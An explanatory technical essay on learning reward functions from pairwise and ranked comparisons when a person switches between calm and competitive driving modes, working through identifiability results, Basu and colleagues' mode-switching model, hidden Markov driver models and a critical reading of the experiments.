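Suppose the person on the motorway is calm for half of the questions and competitive for the other half, and the data doesn't record which are which. She picks "yield" 90% of the time when calm and 10% of the time when competitive, so she picks it 50% of the time overall. A fixed reward can match that rate only by giving both clips the same score. Equal scores would imply that she doesn't care whether her car yields, although she has a strong preference in either mode.

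The fixed reward still captures some of what she wants. If one clip in a pair is better by 0.5 on both speed and clearance, the calm weights, (1.0, 5.4), and the competitive weights, (5.4, 1.0), both put it ahead by 3.2, so she picks it 96% of the time in either mode. The fixed weights, (3.2, 3.2), reproduce both this rate and the 50% rate on the contested pair. They correctly show that she likes speed and clearance, but not how much of one she would give up for the other, which is the information the car needs when another driver merges.

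A planner that uses these weights may choose something she wants in neither mode. Say the car could also close the gap halfway, with the features (0.66, 0.66). Under the fixed weights this scores 4.22, and yielding and closing the gap each score 4.16, so the car goes halfway. In each mode, however, her favourite manoeuvre scores 5.26 and the halfway one 4.22, so she would prefer the halfway one only 26% of the time. (It is still the best choice on average for a car that cannot tell which mode she is in.)

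If she is calm for 80% of the questions, she picks "yield" with a probability of 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.74. The fitted reward now favours yielding, but the reward difference, or log-odds, is only 1.05, less than half of her calm difference of 2.20. The best a fixed reward can do on this pair is to predict "yield" every time, which is right 74% of the time. A computer that knew her mode would be right 90% of the time. All of the lost accuracy comes from the competitive 20% of questions, where the fixed prediction is right only 10% of the time.

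### The fit depends on the questions

If being cut off makes a person competitive, the share of her answers that are competitive depends on what share of the questions follow a cut-in, which is set by the researcher or the program that builds the questions. Suppose she is competitive after every cut-in and calm after every polite merge. She picks "yield" 74% of the time when cut-ins come before 20% of the questions, but 26% of the time when they come before 80%, so the computer learns opposite trade-offs from the same person.

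A car trained on the first set of questions will yield every time. On a road where 70% of merges are cut-ins, this matches what she would choose only 34% of the time, worse than a coin toss. The computer has summarised her answers correctly, but the traffic on the road differs from the traffic in the questions. With more answers to the same mix of questions, the computer would assign a higher probability to the same wrong trade-off.

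The fitted reward also depends on which pairs she compares. Suppose three clips trade speed for clearance: A with the features (0, 1), B with (0.5, 0.5) and C with (1, 0). If she is calm 80% of the time, she picks A over B 74% of the time, B over C 74% and A over C 79%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, odds multiply, so odds of 2.85 to 1 for A over B and for B over C imply odds of 8.1 to 1 for A over C, or 89%. She picks A over C only 79% of the time, so no fixed reward can produce all three rates.

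Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that in such cases the usual fitting method finds the scores whose predicted probabilities are closest to the real ones on average, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. Closeness is measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare probabilities. If the three pairs appear equally often, the fit predicts 69%, 69% and 84%. If nearly all the questions compare A with C, it gets that pair right but predicts 66% for the other two. So when the response model is wrong, two methods of choosing questions can settle on different rewards for the same person, however long they run.

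To measure the error that remains, Pukdee and colleagues also simulated preferences among 16 items, once following the Bradley-Terry model and once breaking it in a way that left the best-fitting scores unchanged. With 128 comparisons, the predicted probabilities were off by an average of 6.9 percentage points in the first case and 10.2 in the second. With 131,072, the errors were 2.8 and 6.6 points. The learned scores approached the best-fitting ones in both cases, but in the second even the best-fitting scores predict some pairs badly.

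### Why more comparisons need not help

In the worst case, the data reveal nothing about the modes. Suppose a person has the weights w half of the time and −w the other half. If she picks the first clip of a pair with probability p in one mode, she picks it with probability 1 − p in the other, so the average is 0.50 for every pair, whatever w is. However many comparisons are collected, they cannot distinguish strongly opposed modes from mildly opposed ones, or either from coin tosses.

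Exact opposites are implausible in traffic, because nobody is likely to switch to wanting less speed and less clearance. But her two modes can still rank some clips in opposite orders. Clips A, B and C score 5.4, 3.2 and 1.0 when she is calm, and 1.0, 3.2 and 5.4 when she is competitive. If the program asks only about trade-offs like these, an equal mixture of the two modes looks like indifference on every pair. Other pairs can show that the fixed weights don't fit. If one clip is slower by 0.2 but has 0.8 more clearance, the fixed weights (3.2, 3.2) predict that she picks it 87% of the time, but she actually picks it 71% of the time. A researcher who saw this gap would know that something was wrong with the model, but not necessarily that she had two modes. Another possible explanation is that extra clearance matters less to her once there is plenty of it.

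The computer's confidence doesn't reliably reveal the problem either. Suppose, as before, that it considers only the calm and the competitive weights, and that it asks the contested question 100 times while her mode varies at random. Opposite answers cancel out, but a surplus of two is enough to make the computer at least 98% sure of one set of weights. The answers split exactly 50–50 only 8% of the time, so in the other 92% of cases the computer becomes at least that sure of a set determined by chance.

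Statisticians call a model *identifiable* if unlimited data would determine its parameters. In *Learning a Mixture of Two Multinomial Logits* (2018), Chierichetti, Kumar and Tomkins studied people who pick one item from a small set, and whose choices reflect one of two equally common sets of preferences. They showed that this model is not identifiable from choices between two items, but is identifiable if the data also include choices among three. In 2019, Basu and colleagues cited this result as showing that pairwise comparisons can teach only a single reward function.

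Later work shows that this reading is too strong. In *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proved that a mixture of two Bradley-Terry models is *generically* identifiable, meaning that comparisons determine both sets of scores and their shares except in special cases, such as exact opposites in equal shares. Parameters drawn at random would have zero probability of hitting one of these cases. The survey *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) gives the condition as at least five items with every pair compared. *Learning an arbitrary mixture of two multinomial logits* (2020) had already reached a similar conclusion for choices from sets, with shares that need not be equal.

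These theorems assume unlimited answers, so they offer little assurance to someone who has only 50. If the second mode is −0.9w instead of −w, the mixture is no longer one of the exceptions, but the pooled rate is still only 51.1% on a pair with a reward difference of 2.2 in the first mode. Reliably distinguishing that rate from 50% would take more than 8,000 answers about that pair.

Suppose the car has identified the mixture perfectly, so it knows that she is calm 80% of the time and exactly what she wants in each mode. Its best prediction on the contested pair is still right only 74% of the time unless it also knows which mode she is in now. To work that out, it needs a model of how she switches between modes.

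### Asking for rankings instead

Asking a person to pick the best of three clips can reveal modes that pairwise comparisons don't. In the equal mixture of her two modes, clips A, B and C each win half of their comparisons with each of the others. But when the computer shows all three and asks for the best, she picks B only 10% of the time, because it is her second choice in both modes. An indifferent person would pick it a third of the time. The three-way choice reveals the modes because she answers the whole question in one mode, so her answer gives evidence about which preferences go together.

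Pairwise comparisons can provide some of the same information if the computer knows which answers she gave in the same mood. If she is asked the contested question twice in the same mood, she gives the same answer both times with a probability of 82%, while an indifferent person does so half the time.

How large do the questions have to be? Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, answered this for rankings. In the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry, a person picks the best item, sets it aside, picks the best of the rest, and so on. Zhao and colleagues proved that rankings of 2k − 1 or fewer items can never determine a mixture of k such models. The three clips above can therefore show that she is not indifferent, but they can't pin down both modes. They also proved that rankings of m items generically do determine the mixture if

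k ≤ ⌊(m − 2)/2⌋!

where the brackets mean rounding down and the exclamation mark is a factorial. Six items are enough for two modes and eight are enough for six. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. For two modes, *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (2019) shows that full rankings of four items will do, and so will choices from sets of two, three and four.

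Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) brought this idea to robots in *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*. Their learner assumes that each ranking comes from one of several reward functions, and it estimates each function's weights and how often it applies. Nobody has to label which function produced each ranking, and such labels would be hard to assign. Myers and colleagues point out that it is unclear which driving counts as aggressive, and that sorting the data by person would not help much because a usually timid driver may become aggressive when in a hurry.

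The first experiment compared a learner that assumed one reward function with a learner that assumed two. In each of 100 runs, a pair of simulated users with different weights answered 15 questions, each a ranking of six trajectories. The typical error of the two-reward learner fell with more answers. The typical error of the one-reward learner stayed roughly constant, and its average error grew, mainly because of the pairs of users who differed most. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the one-reward learner, because the error adds up the distances from the learned weights to both users' true weights, and a single set of weights cannot be close to two distant ones. The result confirms that the problem exists but doesn't show how much worse the robot would behave.

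The learner also needs the number of modes in advance. In another simulation with five true modes, Myers and colleagues tried assuming one, three, five and seven. Only assuming one mode gave significantly worse results, so guessing too high seems fairly safe.

They then tested the method with people in two studies. In the first, 24 participants ranked six clips of a simulated spacecraft at a time. Before each ranking, the researchers told them to favour either soft landings (60% of the time) or staying in the air (40%), and did not give the learner these instructions. In the second, 26 participants worked in pairs and ranked clips of a robot arm putting a banana on one of three shelves, and the learner's data did not show which of the two had answered. Choosing questions by information gain instead of at random reduced the number of rankings needed by about 35% in the first study and about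 10% in the second.

Both studies compared ways of choosing questions, so the savings are not evidence that people have modes. The researchers created the modes by giving instructions or by mixing two people's answers. Neither study included a participant whose own preferences shifted in response to what someone else did. On the motorway, rankings would also work only if she stayed in the same mode while watching all six clips, and a clip of a cut-in might change her mode partway through.

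### Choosing questions after a change

A single lasting change causes a different problem, because the old answers still count toward the computer's belief. Suppose the computer again considers only the calm and the competitive weights, and she answers the contested question 20 times while calm, typically saying "yield" 18 times. If she then becomes competitive for good, it takes about 20 more answers just to make the two possibilities equally likely again. The later the change comes, the longer the recovery takes. In the meantime, a program that chooses its own questions picks ones that would be informative if its outdated belief were right.

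In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) simulated users whose preferences changed. The choices were moral ones, such as which of two patients should receive a kidney, but the users scored options with a weighted sum of features, as in the driving work. Each user answered up to 50 comparisons and changed weights once, after 10, 20 or 30. The researchers compared random questions with two active methods, one of which chose questions by information gain.

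With five features, the information-gain method recovered well. It overtook random questions within 10 more questions when users started to judge by their most important feature alone after question 10, and within 20 when users switched to completely new weights. With ten features, both active methods often did no better than random questions for the rest of the session after a drastic or late change, and sometimes did worse.

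Another of their simulations is closer to a person who switches back and forth. Before every comparison, the simulated user drew new weights at random around a fixed centre. At almost every level of this variation, neither active method did better than random questions. When the weights stayed fixed and noise affected only the final choice, information gain kept its advantage. The benefit of choosing questions carefully thus seems to depend on preferences being stable, which is in doubt here.

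Keswani and colleagues suggest discarding early answers or giving more weight to recent ones. This is sensible if the person's preferences have changed permanently. But if she alternates between modes, it would discard or underweight her calm answers just before she calms down and they become useful again.

In one study, people answered 60 kidney-allocation questions a day for ten days, and many participants' weights varied considerably between sessions even though no other agent was provoking them. A difference between two of a driver's answers therefore doesn't by itself show that a cut-in changed what she wanted.

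### When one fixed reward is enough

Shifts between modes do no harm if the modes rank the relevant options the same way. If she answers less consistently when tired, the car should still drive the same way as when she is alert. The calm and competitive modes also share rankings in many scenes. If the next lane is empty and changing lanes gives her both more speed and more clearance than yielding or closing the gap, she wants to change lanes in either mode. Any weighted average of the two modes' weights preserves every ranking they share, and the fixed weights (3.2, 3.2) are such an average. A fixed reward might therefore do her little harm in light traffic.

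A fixed reward is also enough if the features capture whatever causes the shift, such as the cut-in. This agrees with the result of Pukdee and colleagues, who let scores depend on the context of a comparison. If the Bradley-Terry model holds within each context and the scoring rule is flexible enough, the fit recovers the true probabilities for the pairs in the data. But if she is also more competitive when she is late for work, and nothing in the data shows when she is late, the computer will still average over her late and unhurried days.

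## How can a model learn both the preferences and what makes them switch?

How often a person is calm or competitive isn't enough to determine which mode she is in when the next driver merges. The 2019 model of Basu and colleagues predicts her mode from what she has just seen. Each mode has its own reward weights, w_calm and w_comp, and the Bradley-Terry model still describes her answers within a mode. A second set of weights determines how likely each mode is after a given clip. The two sets make up her reward dynamics. The computer has to learn both from her answers alone, because she never reports her mode.

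### The hierarchical query

The data for this come from *hierarchical queries*. Each one starts with a context clip, such as a polite merge or a cut-in, which she watches without answering. She then compares two clips that continue from the end of the context clip. After that, she compares two more, which continue from the end of the clip she picked. This second pair starts with the other car in front of her if she chose to yield, or still in the next lane if she chose to close the gap.

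In the experiments, each query had two comparisons, so a person watched five clips and gave two answers. The program needs seven clips to cover both possible first answers. Longer chains are possible. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) also allows more than two clips per step, which could help reveal the person's modes.

### What makes the mode change

The switching rule depends on a *mode-utility function*, which scores how well each mode suits what has just happened. Like the reward, it is a weighted sum of the clip's features:

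U_calm(ξ) = γ_calm·φ(ξ) and U_comp(ξ) = γ_comp·φ(ξ)

The weights γ are separate from the reward weights w. The 2019 paper writes them as β, but Basu (2019), in *Personalizing Autonomous Driving with Rich Human Guidance*, uses γ, which avoids confusion with the temperature parameter. If all switches are equally plausible beforehand, the probability of the calm mode depends only on the difference between the two utilities:

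P(calm | ξ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(U_calm(ξ) − U_comp(ξ))))

This is the same logistic function that predicts her choice between two clips, now applied to two modes.

Suppose γ_calm is (0, 5) and γ_comp is (5, 0), so that clearance favours the calm mode and speed the competitive one. Let the context clip have the features (0.5, 0.9) when the other driver merges politely and (0.5, 0.1) when the other driver cuts in. After the polite merge the utilities are 4.5 for calm and 2.5 for competitive, which makes the calm mode 0.88 likely. After the cut-in they are 0.5 and 2.5, and the calm mode is only 0.12 likely. She still picks "yield" 90% of the time when calm and 10% when competitive, so the predicted probability of "yield" is

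- after a polite merge: 0.88 × 0.90 + 0.12 × 0.10 = 0.80
- after a cut-in: 0.12 × 0.90 + 0.88 × 0.10 = 0.20

Basu and colleagues motivate the mode-utility function with the example of a calm driver who becomes aggressive after someone cuts in front of her, because she thinks an aggressive driver would have prevented it by keeping a shorter gap. The formula contains only the features of the drive that happened, not those of the drive she imagines. The weights γ are therefore better read as a summary of which clips tend to come before which mood than as a description of her reasoning.

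Also, a cut-in can affect the prediction only if it changes the features. The driving experiments used five features, of which only the last concerns the traffic: the ego car's speed, its distance from the edges of the road, its distance from the lane centre, its alignment with the road, and its distance from other cars. If two drivers cut in and end up equally close, but only one signals, the model can't distinguish them, even if the person can.

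Some switches may be more plausible than others whatever she has just seen. The designer expresses this with a matrix G, in which the entry G(m, n) is the prior probability of moving from mode m to mode n. The full rule multiplies this prior by the effect of the clip and rescales the result:

P(n | m, ξ) = G(m, n) exp(U_n(ξ)) / Σ_k G(m, k) exp(U_k(ξ))

When a clip gives every mode the same utility, G alone determines the switch. Basu and colleagues note that psychiatrists use similar matrices to model changes of mood. They suggest three kinds of G, which have very different consequences.

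| Prior matrix G | Switches it allows | What the next mode depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Any mode to any other | The preceding clip |
| Identity | None | The starting mode |
| Band | Only between neighbouring modes, such as defensive to neutral | The preceding clip and the previous mode |

The computer learns w and γ, but it doesn't learn G. If the designer chooses the wrong matrix, the data can't correct it.

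### From two answers to a belief

To work out how probable a pair of answers is, the computer has to consider every sequence of modes the person might have gone through. Call her modes m₀ during the context clip, m₁ during the first comparison and m₂ during the second. Let ξ₀ be the context clip, ξ₁ the clip she picked first, and a₁ and a₂ her two answers. Then

P(a₁, a₂ | w, γ) = Σ P(m₀) · P(m₁ | m₀, ξ₀) · P(a₁ | m₁) · P(m₂ | m₁, ξ₁) · P(a₂ | m₂)

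where the sum runs over all sequences (m₀, m₁, m₂). With two modes there are eight of them. The starting probability P(m₀) is the share of time that G alone would put her in each mode in the long run. After each query, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of every combination of w and γ by this sum.

Suppose another driver cuts in and she picks "yield", then picks "yield" again when a similar choice comes up in the second comparison. The first clip she picked has the features (0.4, 0.9), which give the calm mode a probability of 0.92 for the second comparison. If G is uniform, her mode during the context clip makes no difference, and only four sequences matter.

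| Mode in first comparison | Mode in second comparison | Probability of these modes and both answers |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | Calm | 0.12 × 0.90 × 0.92 × 0.90 = 0.089 |
| Calm | Competitive | 0.12 × 0.90 × 0.08 × 0.10 = 0.001 |
| Competitive | Calm | 0.88 × 0.10 × 0.92 × 0.90 = 0.073 |
| Competitive | Competitive | 0.88 × 0.10 × 0.08 × 0.10 = 0.001 |

The total is 0.164. Given her answers, there is a 55% chance that the cut-in left her calm and a 45% chance that she was competitive but answered out of character.

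Naming the modes causes a problem called *label switching*. If the computer swaps the calm and competitive weights in both w and γ, no probability changes, so the data can't determine which mode is mode 1. The belief then has two mirror-image peaks. Averaging over both would give an estimate of (3.2, 3.2) for each mode, the same compromise as with a fixed reward.

Basu and colleagues prevent this by requiring mode 1 to be the one with the larger first entry in γ. If speed is the first feature, the competitive mode becomes mode 1, since its entry is 5 and the calm mode's is 0. This rule works less well when the first feature hardly affects the switches, because the two entries are then nearly equal and a small error in the estimate can make the wrong labelling satisfy the rule.

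Only the difference between γ_calm and γ_comp affects the probabilities, so the researchers learned that difference directly. With five features and two modes, this leaves 15 unknown numbers, compared with five for a fixed reward. The researchers sampled these numbers with the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, which is also used for fixed rewards. But the belief is no longer log-concave with two modes, so it can have separate peaks even after the labels are fixed. The algorithm would eventually visit every peak, but it may find only one in a limited number of steps.

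Basu and colleagues also limit the size of the weights. Bıyık gives the limit as a length of 1 for each mode's reward weights and mode-utility weights, which is restrictive when features run from 0 to 1. In the motorway example, the log-odds of the calm mode fall by 4 between a polite merge and a cut-in, but under this limit they could fall by at most 1.6. Bıyık's response model has a coefficient that can make choices more consistent, but the switching rule has no equivalent. A designer who expects strong reactions to other drivers would have to put the features on a larger scale or raise the limit.

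The program chooses the next hierarchical query by volume removal, as in the 2017 driving work, but now over pairs of answers. It looks for the context clip and comparisons that maximise

E[1 − P(a₁, a₂ | w, γ)]

averaged over the current belief and over the four possible pairs of answers. This is largest, at 0.75, when all four pairs look equally likely. The flaw in volume removal for ordinary questions therefore carries over: a query with identical clips in both comparisons gets the maximum score but reveals nothing. Bıyık still used volume removal for hierarchical queries in 2022.

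### How long does a mood last?

In their experiments, Basu and colleagues simplified the model, which removed its memory. They first restricted G so that the designer chooses only which switches are possible, and all possible switches from a given mode have the same prior probability. They did this to eliminate the constant that rescales the switching probabilities, although with two modes that constant is a sum of only two terms. They then used two modes and allowed every switch, which sets all four entries of G to 0.5.

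With a uniform G, the mode in each comparison depends only on the preceding clip. P(m₁ | m₀, ξ₀) becomes p(m₁ | ξ₀), and P(m₂ | m₁, ξ₁) becomes p(m₂ | ξ₁). The starting mode m₀ then drops out, as Basu notes, and the sum becomes

Σ p(m₁ | ξ₀) · P(a₁ | m₁) · p(m₂ | ξ₁) · P(a₂ | m₂)

over the four combinations of m₁ and m₂. Every factor contains m₁ or m₂, but none contains both. The double sum is therefore the product of two single sums:

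P(a₁, a₂ | w, γ) = [Σ p(m | ξ₀) · P(a₁ | m)] × [Σ p(m | ξ₁) · P(a₂ | m)]

This form of the formula follows directly from the one Basu and colleagues published, though they don't write it this way. In the example, the first bracket is 0.196 and the second is 0.836, so their product is again 0.164.

Each bracket is the probability of one answer given the clip before it. The implemented model is a pair of reward functions, and the previous clip determines how much weight each one gets. Machine-learning researchers call this form a *mixture of experts*. Only the clip she picked carries over from one comparison to the next. Her second answer doesn't help the computer work out which mode she was in for the first. The chance that the cut-in left her calm is 55% with or without that answer.

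This means a cut-in directly affects only one answer. If she yields in the first comparison, the model predicts "yield" in the second with a probability of 0.84, whether the query began with a polite merge or a cut-in. A real person might well stay annoyed longer than one clip. She might also mind having yielded only if the other driver was rude, and the model can't represent that unless the features of the yielding clip show how the merge began.

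In the motorway example, yielding makes the user calmer. This also conflicts with the story that motivated the work, in which having to slow down for an aggressive driver makes her competitive. No other choice of γ would remove the conflict, because with only two features, the probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12 determine the difference between γ_calm and γ_comp. With a third feature, such as how hard her own car brakes, a polite merge could calm her while a sudden slowdown annoyed her.

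The factorisation also means that two separate queries, each with its own context clip and a single comparison, would give a likelihood of the same form as the chain of questions. The chain saves some viewing time, since it takes five clips instead of six. But the program gives up control of the second context, because the person's first answer decides which clip comes before the second comparison. With separate queries, the program could show her the same choice once after a polite merge and once after a cut-in.

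The record of the preceding clip lets the computer distinguish a preference that switches from indifference. Suppose she sees the contested question equally often after polite merges and after cut-ins. "Yield" wins half the time overall, so she looks indifferent if the computer pools her answers. But when it sorts them by context clip, "yield" wins 80% of the time in one group and 20% in the other. If the only alternative were that the context makes no difference, about 15 answers would typically be enough to favour the right explanation by 20 to 1.

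The computer would need far more answers to separate the strength of her preferences from the strength of the switch. Suppose instead that she gave her preferred answer 99% of the time in each mode, and that the calm mode was only 81% likely after a polite merge and 19% likely after a cut-in. She would still answer "yield" to the contested question 80% of the time after a polite merge and 20% after a cut-in. Showing her two clips that differ twice as much would help. After a polite merge, she would pick the clip that suits the calm mode 87% of the time in the original case and 81% in the new one. But reliably detecting that six-point gap takes well over a hundred answers.

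Basu says that modelling the transitions solves the problem that pairwise comparisons may not determine two modes. The 2019 paper is more cautious and leaves theoretical guarantees to further research, at least for more modes or longer queries. This caution seems right because, although contexts that change the share of each mode provide information that pooled comparisons lack, they also add unknown weights that the computer has to learn from the same answers.

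### A mood that persists

A person's mode might instead last for the whole session, or at least for a whole query. Setting G to the identity matrix models this case. After rescaling, every mode has a probability of 1 of staying the same, so the mode-utility function has no effect and nothing the person sees can change her mode.

Suppose she starts in either mode with equal probability, which is one option Basu suggests for this case, and answers two contested questions. She says "yield" both times with a probability of

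0.5 × 0.90² + 0.5 × 0.10² = 0.41

In the implemented model, by contrast, if neither of the preceding clips favours either mode, each answer is "yield" with a probability of 0.5, independently of the other, so she says "yield" twice with a probability of 0.25. In both cases half of her answers are "yield" on average, so we can distinguish a lasting mood from a fleeting one only by how her answers cluster.

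A chained query can hide this difference. If she picks the yielding clip in the first comparison, that clip comes before the second comparison and raises the probability of the calm mode to 0.92. The implemented model then predicts that she yields both times with probability 0.5 × 0.84 = 0.42, almost the same as for a persistent mood. Two matching answers could therefore mean that her mood lasted or that the clip she picked put her in the same mood again. To tell which, the program would have to show her something else between the comparisons, such as another driver cutting in.

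Most people are presumably somewhere in between, with moods that tend to last but can change, and the general model can represent this. Suppose each mode has a prior probability of 0.9 of continuing and 0.1 of switching. After a cut-in, someone who was calm beforehand has a 0.55 probability of still being calm, while someone who was competitive has about a 0.01 probability of becoming calm. Their chances of yielding are 54% and 11% respectively, whereas the implemented model gives both of them 20%.

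The 2019 simplification rules out such a matrix because it requires equal prior probabilities for all the switches it allows, including staying in the same mode. With two modes, the designer can allow switching in both directions, in only one, or not at all. None of these options describes a driver who stays irritated for a few minutes after a cut-in and then calms down. To model that driver, the designer would have to specify how persistent moods are, or the computer would have to learn it.

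### Hidden Markov models of drivers

Other researchers have used *hidden Markov models* to learn how likely a driver is to stay in the same state. In these models, a hidden state changes from one time step to the next with probabilities that depend on the current state, and each state produces different observable behaviour. The general form of the 2019 model is of this type, but its switching probabilities also depend on the last clip. In the implemented form, the hidden state does not depend on the previous hidden state.

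Zhang, Wu and Sun (2025), in *Markov Regime-Switching Intelligent Driver Model for Interpretable Car-Following Behavior*, extend the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula that computes a driver's acceleration from her speed, the gap to the car ahead and the difference in speed between the two cars. The formula has five parameters, such as the driver's desired speed. Real drivers respond to the same situation in different ways, and a single set of parameters averages over these responses, a criticism that also applies to fixed rewards. Zhang and colleagues therefore give each hidden state, which they call a regime, its own values for the five parameters. Examples of regimes include aggressive acceleration and steady following.

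Their model learns the transition probabilities from the data, starting from a prior that favours staying in the same regime. A second hidden state tracks traffic conditions, such as free flow or stop-and-go. The transition matrix covers every combination of regime and traffic condition, so a driver's next regime can depend on both. In principle, it could show that a driver becomes aggressive after a spell of stop-and-go traffic and stays that way for a while.

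Zhang and colleagues had far more data than a set of comparisons provides. They selected 100 pairs of cars from drone recordings of German motorways, in which one car followed the other for more than 50 seconds. At five measurements per second, that is more than 25,000 measurements. Fifty hierarchical queries produce only 100 answers, and each carries at most one bit of information. Having so little data may be a good practical reason to let the designer supply G, but not to assume that moods have no memory.

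The recordings also show what drivers did, which may differ from what they would want as passengers, as it did for many students in the simulator study. A regime also reflects a brief manoeuvre more than the driver's mood, since even a calm driver sometimes accelerates hard, for example to join a motorway.

Zhang and colleagues mainly use *smoothing*, which estimates the regime at each moment from the whole recording, including what happened afterwards. A car responding to a merging driver has to use *filtering*, which relies only on what has happened so far. Its estimates of a passenger's mood would therefore probably be less accurate than those from a later analysis of the same drive.

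Ordinary hidden Markov models also assume that a state's chance of ending at each step doesn't depend on how long it has already lasted. With five steps per second, a regime that has a 98% chance of continuing at each step lasts ten seconds on average, but it is no more likely to end after a minute than after one second. Zhang and colleagues note that this may not match how long drivers naturally keep up a behaviour, and that *hidden semi-Markov models* can learn the durations separately. Irritation after a cut-in might also need a semi-Markov model, if it usually fades after a few minutes.

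Basu and colleagues compare their approach with earlier models of hidden states. Kulić and Croft used a hidden Markov model in 2007 to estimate a person's emotional state around a robot. Berndt, Emmert and Dietmayer used one in 2008 to recognise which of a predefined set of manoeuvres a driver was about to perform. Morton and Kochenderfer gave each driver a hidden state in 2017, but assumed that it stayed the same throughout a trajectory. Unlike these models, Basu and colleagues' 2019 model learned a reward for each state from comparisons.

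### What the designer has to get right

The designer has to supply the features, and this model uses them to explain both what the person wants and what changes her mood. A feature that is useful for one may be useless for the other. For example, whether the other driver signalled may not matter to her when she compares two later clips, but it may explain why she was calm when she compared them.

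If one mode is more common than the other whatever happens, the features also need to include a constant, such as 1. Without it, a model with a uniform G can't represent a person who is calm 80% of the time regardless of what other drivers do, unless some combination of the existing features is constant.

The designer also has to choose the number of modes. With five features, a third mode would raise the number of unknowns from 15 to 25. Choosing too many modes did little harm when Myers and colleagues learned from rankings, but a ranking of six clips carries much more information than one comparison.

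The model also assumes that her mode stays the same while she compares a pair of clips. But if the other driver swerves at her in one of them, her mode may change before she answers. Which clip she watched last may also matter. The switching rule uses only the clip she picked. A near-collision at the end of a clip she rejected may still be on her mind in the next comparison, but the rule does not take it into account.

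Finally, Basu and colleagues assume that the context clip resets her mood at the start of each query. The implemented model builds this in by giving her earlier mode no effect on the probabilities. But a few seconds of video may not calm a person who has just watched several drivers cut in. If her irritation carries over, the computer will wrongly attribute some of it to the new context clip, and may learn that polite merges make her competitive.

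## What did the experiments on switching preferences show, and what would a better test look like?

Basu and colleagues tested their 2019 model on simulated users with two modes and then on ten people. For the simulated users, they computed the cosine-based alignment metric separately for each mode's reward weights and for the switching weights (the difference between the two modes' γ).

### Recovering the weights of simulated users

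The first simulation used randomly generated features for every clip instead of simulated cars, and the computer didn't try to pick informative questions. The simulated users made no errors. They were always in the mode that the switching rule made more probable, and they always picked the clip that scored higher in that mode. Averaged over five users with randomly drawn weights, the learned weights converged well over the course of 600 hierarchical queries.

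The driving simulations used the five driving features and a database of 10,000 randomly generated hierarchical queries. The researchers compared queries chosen by volume removal with ones drawn at random from the database, again with five sets of true weights and error-free users. Basu gives the average alignment at the end.

| Choice of questions | First mode's weights | Second mode's weights | Switching weights |
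|---|---|---|---|
| Volume removal | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Random | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.63 |

Weights pointing in a random direction would score about 0 for either mode and about 0.14 for the switching weights, where the rule for labelling the modes fixes the sign of one entry. So the computer learned something about all three sets of weights. Active selection sped up the learning of the second mode's weights, and Basu reports that their final alignment was significantly higher than with random questions. It made little difference to the other two sets, where random questions finished marginally ahead.

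An alignment of 0.60 corresponds to an angle of 53 degrees. If the clips' features pointed equally in all directions, switching weights that far off would give the wrong mode the higher probability after about 30% of clips. Reaching this alignment took 600 hierarchical queries to a simulated user, which means 1,200 answers and 3,000 clips. At five seconds a clip, a person would need more than four hours just to watch them.

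The researchers then simulated five noisy users, who switched modes and picked clips with the probabilities in the model. The computer still learned all three sets of weights, but the plotted results run to 2,000 queries, and the switching weights again converged slowly. Basu attributes this to label switching, which the ordering rule did not fully prevent. Another likely reason is that an answer helps identify the switch only if the person would answer differently in the two modes. If she picks the faster and safer clip 96% of the time in either mode, her choice reveals almost nothing about which mode the last clip put her in.

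The computer also learned a mode's reward weights faster when the user was in that mode more often. In the plotted results, the first mode's share ranged from 39% to 60%. This makes sense because more of the answers then depend on those weights. So the computer would learn slowest about a rare mode, such as a usually calm person's reaction to being cut off.

These simulated users were all generated from the model being tested. They had exactly two modes, their current mode depended only on the last clip, and the algorithm was given the form of both the switching rule and the response model. The simulations show that the method can recover such preferences, given enough answers, but they aren't evidence that people have them. Basu and colleagues also didn't fit a fixed reward to the same simulated answers, so the simulations don't show how much worse its predictions would have been.

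### Ten people and five trajectories

For the study with people, Basu and colleagues first learned a general set of reward dynamics from 50 hierarchical queries. They used these as each participant's starting belief, so that the computer would already favour legal driving. They don't report how many more queries each participant answered.

In the second part, participants watched a context clip and then five trajectories that continued from it. For each trajectory, they rated their agreement with "I would like to ride this car" on a seven-point scale. Two of the trajectories were the best the planner could find under the learned weights, one for each mode. Two came from perturbed versions of those weights, and one from random weights.

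Trajectories planned with the learned weights received the highest ratings, by a statistically significant margin, and those planned with the random weights received the lowest. This is reasonable evidence that the method learned something about what the participants wanted, but the alternatives were weak. The researchers made the perturbed weights by adding random noise to the learned ones, with a standard deviation of half the length of the whole weight vector. Noise of that size on all five weights would typically turn the vector by about 45 degrees, although the researchers limited the changes to the weights for staying on the road and avoiding collisions. For the random weights, the noise was four times as large, which leaves little of the learned direction.

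The researchers had also predicted that some people would change their preferences depending on how the other drivers behaved. Participants sometimes rated one mode's trajectory highly and sometimes the other's, but the ratings did not depend significantly on the mode.

The study can't show that two reward functions are better than one, because none of the five trajectories came from a single reward function fitted to all of a participant's answers. The learned weights for the two modes were nearly equal, so a single reward function would probably have been close to both, and participants might have liked its trajectory just as much.

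### Why the two modes came out alike

To compare the modes, Basu and colleagues averaged the features of the clips in their database, scored that average with each mode's weights, and took the percentage difference between the scores, which ranged from 6% to 12% across participants. This is a poor measure of whether the modes' preferences differ. The average features of the two motorway clips, yielding and closing the gap, are (0.65, 0.65). The calm weights, (1.0, 5.4), and the competitive weights, (5.4, 1.0), both give this average a score of 4.16, so the difference is 0% even though the two modes usually lead to opposite choices. Doubling the calm weights would produce a difference of 100% without changing the ranking of any clips. There is better evidence that the modes were alike, because each participant's two sets of weights pointed in broadly the same direction.

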